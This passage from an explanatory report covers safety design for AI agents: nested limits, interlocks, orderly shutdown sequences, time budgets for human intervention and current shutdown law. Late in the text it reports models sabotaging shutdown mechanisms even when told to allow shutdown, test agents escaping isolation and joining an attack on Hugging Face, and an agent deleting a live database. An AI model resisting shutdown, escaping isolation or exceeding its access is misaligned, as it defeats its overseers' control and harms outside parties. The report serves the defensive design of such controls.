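False trips can also make staff careless when real danger is rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 would cause serious damage, and a trip catches it but also stops 1% of the harmless tasks. Staff would deal with about 100 false trips for every real one, and might soon approve every restart without looking. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) says that circuit breakers and quotas keep a service available but sacrifice the task and need careful tuning. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that manage computer networks, says that the people deploying an agent must calibrate its risk limit and should not take it from the model.

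Designers can rely less on any single threshold by nesting limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an isolated process with restricted files, then a restricted network, then limits on requests and spending. Each limit makes the agent safer but less useful, so the designer looks for the tightest set that still lets the agent do its job.

### An agent behind eleven interlocks

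Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested agents in a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen and has a complete set of trips. Eight ordinary controllers keep the plant steady, and eleven interlocks override them when a temperature, pressure or level crosses its limit. Six of the interlocks also shut the plant down. Like an operator, the agent can change a controller's target, adjust production or start a standby pump, but it can't alter or bypass an interlock.

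Each of the 20 scenarios had one, two or three faults, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. Without an agent, 18 ended in a shutdown. Vyas and Mercangöz then tried four models with several ways of checking the agent's proposals before they reached the plant. The table gives the number of shutdowns out of 20.

| Model | No check | Second call to the same model | Fixed rules | Simulation of the next 30 minutes |
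|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new alarms | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 7 | 12 |

The fixed rules covered the agent's authority, its evidence and the required procedure. They helped the weakest model most, though the forms they required may have helped as much as the rules themselves. Review by the same model worsened results in two of the five rows and improved them in one. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two shutdowns may be due to chance.

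The interlocks stayed active in every run. In one scenario, an agent responded to a leaking drum by lowering the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The interlock shut the plant down about 23 minutes into the run instead of 46, so the agent's mistake led only to an earlier shutdown. In four scenarios in which the plant lost cooling, no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated would have kept the plant within its limits, though a combination might have.

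An interlock can also send the correct command to a broken device. In some scenarios, the interlock commanded the hydrogen vent to open fully while a fault held it at 20%. An agent's trip has the same weakness if it revokes an access token that an outside service keeps accepting for several minutes.

The simulated clock stopped while the agents were thinking, which makes their results look better than they should. With the 30-minute simulation as its check, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, per decision. The fastest fault shut the plant down about seven minutes after it began. On a running clock, the agent would have had almost no time left for detecting the fault or for its action to take effect.

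### From motors and reactors to office work

None of these tests moved real equipment. Tripathi and colleagues used data from a real beamline for their analysis but sent the motor commands to a simulated controller. Taukoor and colleagues took one set of rules from a real machine's control program and scored written answers without carrying out any command. In their tests, the description of the machine was always complete and current, and the interlocks in the chemical plant always had true readings, whereas real sensors drift, stick and report late.

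The results still support keeping fixed checks outside the model, and this should also apply to office and coding agents. Limits are harder to set for these agents. A motor has a measurable end to its travel, but no comparable figure shows how many customer records an agent should change in an hour, because a change to 40,000 records may be a routine price update or a disaster. Files, payments and recipients can at least be counted. A subtle error in a program crosses no limit, so a trip would miss it, just as reviewers missed most of the silent defects in the coding experiment described earlier.

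Software has some advantages in return. A gateway can refuse a command before anything has changed, and a database can be backed up. An agent also has nothing like a reactor's decay heat, so once it stops sending commands it usually causes no new harm, except through processes it has already started or work it has left half done.

### When stopping is not safe

An agent that is reading documents or editing a private copy of a program reaches a safe state as soon as it stops, but stopping during other tasks can create a hazard.

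The simulated chemical plant shows why a trip can't simply switch everything off. When the reactor pressure reaches 4 bar, an interlock turns off the heating and opens the vents, but it keeps fresh material flowing in because the reaction absorbs heat. If the pressure reaches 4.35 bar, a second interlock cuts the flow to 40% and shuts the plant down.

Suppose an agent is paying 400 invoices, and a trip halts it just after it sends payment 251 but before the bank replies. It has paid 250 suppliers and has not paid 149, but nobody knows whether payment 251 went through. The agent may pay that supplier twice if it resumes at 251, or not at all if it resumes at 252. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) includes this kind of fault, where a reply is lost after the action has taken effect, among those an agent's tools should be able to handle.

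Wang and colleagues consider it safe to retry an action if there is evidence that the first attempt did not happen, if repeating the action would change nothing, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. A unique reference on each payment meets the last condition if the bank checks it. Restarting the agent's software does not give the same protection, since Khan found that resuming a paused run could repeat completed actions.

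Whether a data migration is safe to interrupt depends on the plan. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If it stops after 6,000, neither database is complete, and any program that uses only one of them will fail for some customers. If the old database stays complete and in use until a single switch at the end, the agent can stop at any point before the switch and customers will notice nothing. The second plan needs extra storage, like the extra capacity of a larger emergency tank at a nuclear plant. After the switch, going back becomes harder because new orders exist only in the new database.

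Rollback, the obvious remedy, returns a system to an earlier state, but often incompletely. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that deleting the last few steps from an agent's conversation does not restore a file or recall a message. A saved copy of the machine can restore its files, but *Planarian* (2026) points out that the agent may also have changed outside services. The system it describes saves a copy of the local machine and records an opposite action for each change elsewhere, such as cancelling a booking the agent made. A hotel may still refuse the cancellation, and no command can make someone forget an email they have read.

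The agent itself may also need a clean start. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of 63 cases in which an agent had abandoned a line of work. In 25 of them, data left on the server that ran the model changed a later decision, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

An orderly shutdown therefore needs a sequence that someone has worked out in advance. For the payment run, it might be:

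1. Refuse any new payment, but keep the connection to the bank open.
2. Wait up to ten seconds for the bank's reply to the payment already sent.
3. Cancel the payments still waiting in the queue.
4. Record which invoices the agent has paid, which it has not, and which are uncertain.
5. Cancel the agent's access to the bank.
6. Call a person, and wait for that person's approval before restarting.

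Cancelling access first would be quicker, but it could cut off the reply that settles payment 251. However, an agent deleting 470 files a second would delete another 4,700 during a ten-second wait. Designers may therefore want two levels of trip, as in the reactor. An orderly shutdown would apply when the current step is small and limited. An immediate cut-off would apply when the agent is destroying data or someone else may have taken control of it, because a half-finished task would then be the lesser harm.

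A test scenario in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) has a similar sequence, in which the agent holds or cancels queued work, saves its progress, reports its status and waits for clearance. The agent fails if it acknowledges the order to stop but carries on. This behaviour is useful, but a trip that needs the agent's cooperation is not independent of the agent, so a fixed program should be able to run the whole sequence on its own.

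The person who takes over needs the gateway's record of what happened, since the agent's account may be wrong, and needs to know how long the halted task can wait. A paused invoice run may be safe for a week if the invoices are due at the end of the month, but a payroll run paused on the afternoon employees expect their wages may be safe for only an hour. For the payroll run, the designer might choose reduced operation instead of a full stop, such as letting a simple program repeat last month's approved salaries. Bensalem and colleagues similarly list restricting what the agent may do as one response to degraded conditions, alongside human takeover and a "minimal risk condition".

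Restarting needs as much care as stopping. The interlocks in the chemical plant stay tripped until the measurement is well within the limit and a person, or in some cases the agent, requests a reset. If the agent's own decisions caused the trip, a person should request the reset, and only after finding the cause and correcting any fault in the agent's plan or rules.

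## Should AI agent deployments be designed as if nobody will intervene at first?

A version of the nuclear rule for AI agents would need only two sentences:

> When arguing that a deployment is safe, the owner may not count on any human action between the agent's first wrong action and a set time after an alert reaches someone who can stop the agent. During that period, limits, automatic trips and recovery arrangements must keep the harm within a level the owner chose before deployment and leave the task in a state that can wait for a person.

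A wrong action is one the owner did not authorise, or would have refused if asked. If no alert ever arrives, the period never ends, and the owner gets no credit for supervision.

This rule is an inference from plant practice. Perez, the law professor who analysed the incident database, comes close to it in saying that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then calls a person. But Perez doesn't specify a time period or a test that a design must pass.

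Under the rule, supervisors would still watch the agent and should stop it as soon as they see a reason to. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts individual actions, from two slower kinds: monitoring over days or weeks that leads to redesign or retraining, and checks that the system complies with laws and contracts. The rule would withhold credit only from real-time oversight, and only at the start. Decisions made before deployment, such as how much an agent may spend, would still count because they take effect through the limits.

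### Nine seconds and nine hours

Whether a person can help depends on a subtraction:

time left for a person = time until irreversible harm − detection delay − halt time

The two budgets below are illustrations. Apart from the nine seconds, which is how long the PocketOS deletion took, the figures are invented.

| | Database agent | Overnight research agent |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong action | Starts deleting a live database | Misreads the units in a data file at 22:00 |
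| Irreversible harm | After 9 seconds | After 9 hours, when its report goes to clients at 07:00 |
| Detection delay | 2 seconds | 3 hours |
| Halt time | 3 seconds | 1 minute |
| Time left for a person | 4 seconds | 5 hours 59 minutes |
| Time a person needs at the screen | 1 minute | 30 minutes |

The time budget for the database is generous, because it assumes that cutting off the agent's access stops the deletion partway. Even so, the person has 56 seconds too few to decide. If the halt took 35 seconds, the figure OpenAI gives for its research systems, the time left to decide would be minus 28 seconds. Even if detection and the halt were instant, the person would have only nine seconds for a decision that takes a minute. Hiring more supervisors cannot fix this, so the owner has to prevent the agent from deleting the database or make the deletion recoverable.

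The research agent leaves too little time for a person to intervene, because its alert arrives at 01:00, when everyone is asleep. An employee who starts work at 08:30 and needs half an hour to find the error will find it at 09:00, two hours after the clients received the report. That is eight hours after the alert, and the person has less than six.

The owner could pay someone to be on call. If that person takes 15 minutes to wake up and log in, the review ends at 01:45, more than five hours before the deadline. Sending the report at 10:00 instead would be cheaper and would give the employee who starts at 08:30 an hour to spare.

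The detection delay is the least certain figure in the second budget, because many errors set off no alert. Some research suggests that monitors can detect errors in less than three hours. Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose work Perez cites, tested a monitor that caught about 95% of an agent's rule violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That would give a person about seven minutes of warning if the agent takes a step every two minutes, but less than four seconds if it takes a step every second.

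### A fixed period or a calculated one?

The owner's choice between a fixed 30-minute period and a calculated one matters for harm that builds up over tens of minutes, but not for the database agent, because a person is too slow either way.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a customer service agent starts paying $200 a minute in refunds to people who are not owed any. The owner can accept a loss of $5,000, which the refunds would reach after 25 minutes. Detection takes three minutes and the halt takes one, leaving 21 minutes for the staff, who need 12 in drills. A calculated period would let the owner rely on them, with nine minutes to spare.

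Under a fixed 30-minute rule, the owner must assume that the agent runs for 34 minutes and loses $6,800, so the design fails. The owner could limit refunds to $147 a minute, or have a program stop the agent when its refunds reach $5,000. The second option is simple to build and would protect the company even if no staff were available.

The example shows why a fixed period can be useful even if its length is arbitrary. Drills tend to overstate how well staff perform, and an owner who wants to avoid building a limit has a reason to believe the results. Teams also change, and a company that passed with nine minutes to spare in March may have halved its support staff by September.

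But a fixed period in minutes suits agents less well than reactors. A nuclear control room is always staffed, so the 30 minutes give people already at their posts time to work out what has happened. Many agents run when nobody is on duty. For the overnight research agent without an on-call employee, a rule that credited human action 30 minutes after the alert would assume a response from someone who is in bed.

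The British nuclear test offers a way round this, because its 30 minutes are only a minimum. An owner of agents could likewise set a minimum for every deployment and a longer period wherever people would take longer to respond, counting nights, weekends and holidays. For the research agent, that period would be eight hours. Thirty minutes would serve as a first minimum, though it would be a convention for agents, as it is for reactors.

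Passing the test may also take less work for an agent than for a plant. A reactor that must go longer without operator action may need a bigger tank, while an agent may need only a spending limit or a narrower access token, which someone can add in an afternoon. The larger drawback is usually the work that these restrictions prevent, such as the purchases that the shared account blocked in Mohammadi's simulation.

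### Delays and approvals

When harm would happen too fast for a person to stop it, an owner can slow it down. Perez proposes that the law require a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effects. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, a hosting company would keep deleted data recoverable, and a message would go out only after a delay. Perez would limit this to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, and would exempt cases where waiting is itself dangerous, such as an agent closing a security hole during an attack.

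A delay satisfies the rule only if it outlasts the no-credit period, because someone has to act before the delay ends. For PocketOS, that period includes the weekend. Under the 48-hour policy that Railway, its hosting provider, extended after the incident, a deletion ordered at 18:00 on a Friday becomes final at 18:00 on Sunday, 15 hours before staff return at 09:00 on Monday.

If an agent needs a person's approval before it acts, the action doesn't happen when nobody responds. An approval step therefore satisfies the rule without any human action, provided that requests don't go through automatically after a timeout.

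The weakness of requiring approval is approval fatigue, so the owner still needs limits on what a single approved action can do. If an agent asks 60 times a day and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take five hours, so it makes sense to ask only about actions the owner could not reverse.

### Supervision that exists only on paper

The main argument for the rule is that people often fail to use an available stop. Perez describes an accident at a railway station near Boston in February 2026, when an escalator caught a man's clothing and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside the escalator. He died ten days later. After the accident, the transit authority ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about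 two minutes.

Trained professionals also fail to intervene when they should. Airline pilots are supposed to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of cases. Pilots have the training, authority and controls to intervene, while the supervisor of an AI agent may have none of these and may not be looking at the screen.

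Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded, in Perez's summary, that the policies lend legitimacy to those systems by relying on a check that people cannot perform. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

The rule makes this visible before an accident. The owner crosses out every sentence in the safety argument that depends on someone stepping in during the period, then looks at what is left, which at PocketOS would have been almost nothing. The exercise would have helped only if it had led the founder to check what the agent's token could do. But the founder could no longer have cited supervision of the agent as a reason to skip that check.

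It also makes the owner set numerical limits in advance, such as how many records an agent may change in an hour or how much money the company can afford to lose. Even if these limits turn out to be wrong, engineers can design and test against them, and investigators can compare them with what happened.

### Objections to the rule

Nuclear designers start from a list of design basis events, built up over decades. Nobody could write such a list of the ways an AI agent might go wrong. The agent may misread an instruction, guess at a fact, follow commands on a malicious web page or do something no one has thought of.

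An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by listing effects instead of causes. An agent's access tokens determine which files it can delete, which accounts it can pay from and whom it can write to. The owner can work out the worst result of each action without knowing why the agent might take it. The list is short for an invoice agent with access to one account and a daily limit. For an agent with a command line, an internet connection and an administrator's password, the list is endless, so the owner can't show that the harm would stay acceptable and has reason to take away some of the access.

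A second difficulty is that some harm can't be quantified. An owner can count deleted files, but not the damage from a leaked secret, an unfair decision or a subtle mistake in a program. Proxies sometimes help. A company can't put a figure on the harm from an embarrassing email, but it can limit an agent to five recipients outside the company, or hold the agent's work as a draft until a person approves it. Neither measure would reliably catch a hidden defect in code that a reviewer then accepts. The rule offers little protection against that kind of harm, and better testing would probably do more.

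The most serious objection is that a capable AI agent, unlike a falling water level, may look for a way around the trip. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Those tests were artificial. In a separate benchmark of ordinary, harmless scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%.

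In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, not staging a test of shutdown. It had meant to keep about 1,200 of the agents isolated from one another, but they began exchanging messages through a store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. They then reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

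Such behaviour undermines calculations that treat protective layers as independent, because an agent that searches for a gap does not defeat them at random. If the same administrator password opens two layers, the second adds almost no protection once the agent has found the password.

This is a good reason to distrust any single trip, but it doesn't support relying on a supervisor instead. An agent that can get round a gateway may also be able to mislead the person reading its log. Perez points out that a model's output has no effect until an ordinary program carries it out, and that people can cut off that program by revoking its password or closing its connection, whatever the model writes. Process plants face deliberate attacks too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and they found it only because it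 had accidentally shut the plant down. Engineers did not conclude that operators should replace the controllers. For the most capable agents, though, meeting the rule would be only a minimum, and the owner would also need strict isolation and tests by people trying to break it.

Staff may also switch off a trip that keeps stopping harmless work. The owner can discourage this by having every bypass expire after a short time, recording who ordered it, and reducing the agent's access while it lasts. If the deletion limit is off for an hour, the agent should work on a copy of the data during that hour. Railways have long kept passenger alarms despite false stops, and their byelaws punish misuse with a fine. One British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

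Finally, a company might use the rule as an excuse to spend less on supervisors, even though the rule discounts their actions only during the initial period. The owner still has to name someone who will take over after that, show how long that person takes to respond, and show that the halted task can wait until then.

The rule might also spread blame more fairly. Perez cites scholars who use the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without real control over it. If a company's own safety argument assumed that nobody would act in the first 30 minutes, the company could hardly blame a junior employee for failing to act in the first ten seconds.

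These replies are convincing for agents that have narrow access and can only do harm that a program can count, as is true of many agents that handle payments, records and customer accounts. The rule seems worth applying to those agents even without better data on how quickly supervisors respond. The replies are less convincing for agents with broad access, because an owner may meet every limit on the list and still miss the effect that matters.

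### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly address a later stage, when somebody has decided to stop a system. The table compares the main provisions.

| Provision | Status | What it requires | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A way for an overseer to halt a high-risk system in a safe state | None for responding or halting |
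| US AI Kill Switch Act | A bill, introduced in July 2026 | The ability to stop a large AI system or cut off its users | 15 days to report an incident; none for halting |
| South Korea's informatization law | In force | Compliance with an agency's request for an emergency shutdown, unless there is good cause to refuse | None |
| Vietnam's AI law | In force since March 2026 | Repair, suspension or recall after a serious incident | "Promptly" |

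Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain binding requirements to stop something, and only the EU, Korean and Vietnamese laws in the survey's table apply to an AI system in operation. None of the binding provisions Perez reproduces requires a running agent to halt if a person doesn't respond within a set time.

Where these laws set deadlines, they set them in days. California's AI Transparency Act gives a company 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence after discovering that the customer has modified an AI system so that it can no longer label its output. EU authorities may give an operator up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw a system that presents a risk. These periods may suit a dispute about a product on the market, but they are too long to help when an agent is deleting a database.

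Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the closest of these laws to a design rule. The company that supplies a high-risk system must build in a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state for this purpose, and Perez notes that the Act doesn't specify who may order the halt or on what evidence.

The article does not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents may also fall outside the article because they are not high-risk. According to the paper, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its supplier intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.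 A coding agent that maintains a car rental database would probably not be high-risk.

In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, but it had not become law by early October. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

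The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after a "covered incident". That term includes sabotage of a shutdown, an AI system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government would check. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

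Rep. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to AI that takes actions instead of just answering questions. But the emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred, and a cabinet secretary must consult other officials before deciding on an order. The power might limit a disaster that unfolds over days. The requirement to build the controls is more useful for the first minutes, though the bill sets no speed requirement for them.

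Voluntary guidance goes further on design. In 2026, experts from 13 countries drew up recommendations in Singapore that include a principle on interruptibility. People should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. Developers should build a range of responses, from slowing an agent down to ending its run, and whoever controls the computers it runs on should be responsible for reversing its effects. The guidance leaves each deployer to decide when to intervene, and the principle sets no response time.

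The same guidance suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is reasonable for routine work, since a good record is evidence that errors are rare. But the record doesn't show how quickly an error would do damage. An agent that has worked perfectly for a year can still delete a database in nine seconds, so its record is a poor reason to shorten the no-credit period.

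Perez also compares the law on AI with the law on process plants, which developed largely in response to disasters. A plant's owner must identify its safety systems, maintain them and show in a hazard analysis or safety report that they are adequate. Technical standards specify what the automatic shutdown must detect and how reliably it must work. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the operator in charge of a unit order one.

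AI law has borrowed the stop button from this system, but not most of the demonstration that someone can use it in time. The EU Act requires suppliers to assess their oversight measures in documents prepared before sale. A time budget would fit there, but the provisions in Perez's survey do not require one. Microsoft's voluntary Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes closer. It requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each step would take to reach every place where the system runs. This is in effect a halt time, though the standard sets no maximum for it.

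Even an owner who wanted to calculate a halt time might struggle, because several companies usually control different parts of an agent. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt one:

- the model
- its connections to tools
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the processors
- the power supply.

Stopping one part of an agent system may leave the others working. Suppose the model's supplier cuts the agent off in five seconds, but the agent's program keeps retrying a saved command for two minutes, and a payment company works through its queue for another hour. The halt time is then more than an hour, and the owner controls only the agent's program. The EU Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with the companies that provide their components, but Perez finds nothing in it about what those companies must do for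 one another when a system has to stop. Until the law covers this, an owner who wants a reliable time budget will have to get the other companies' halt times by contract and then test them.
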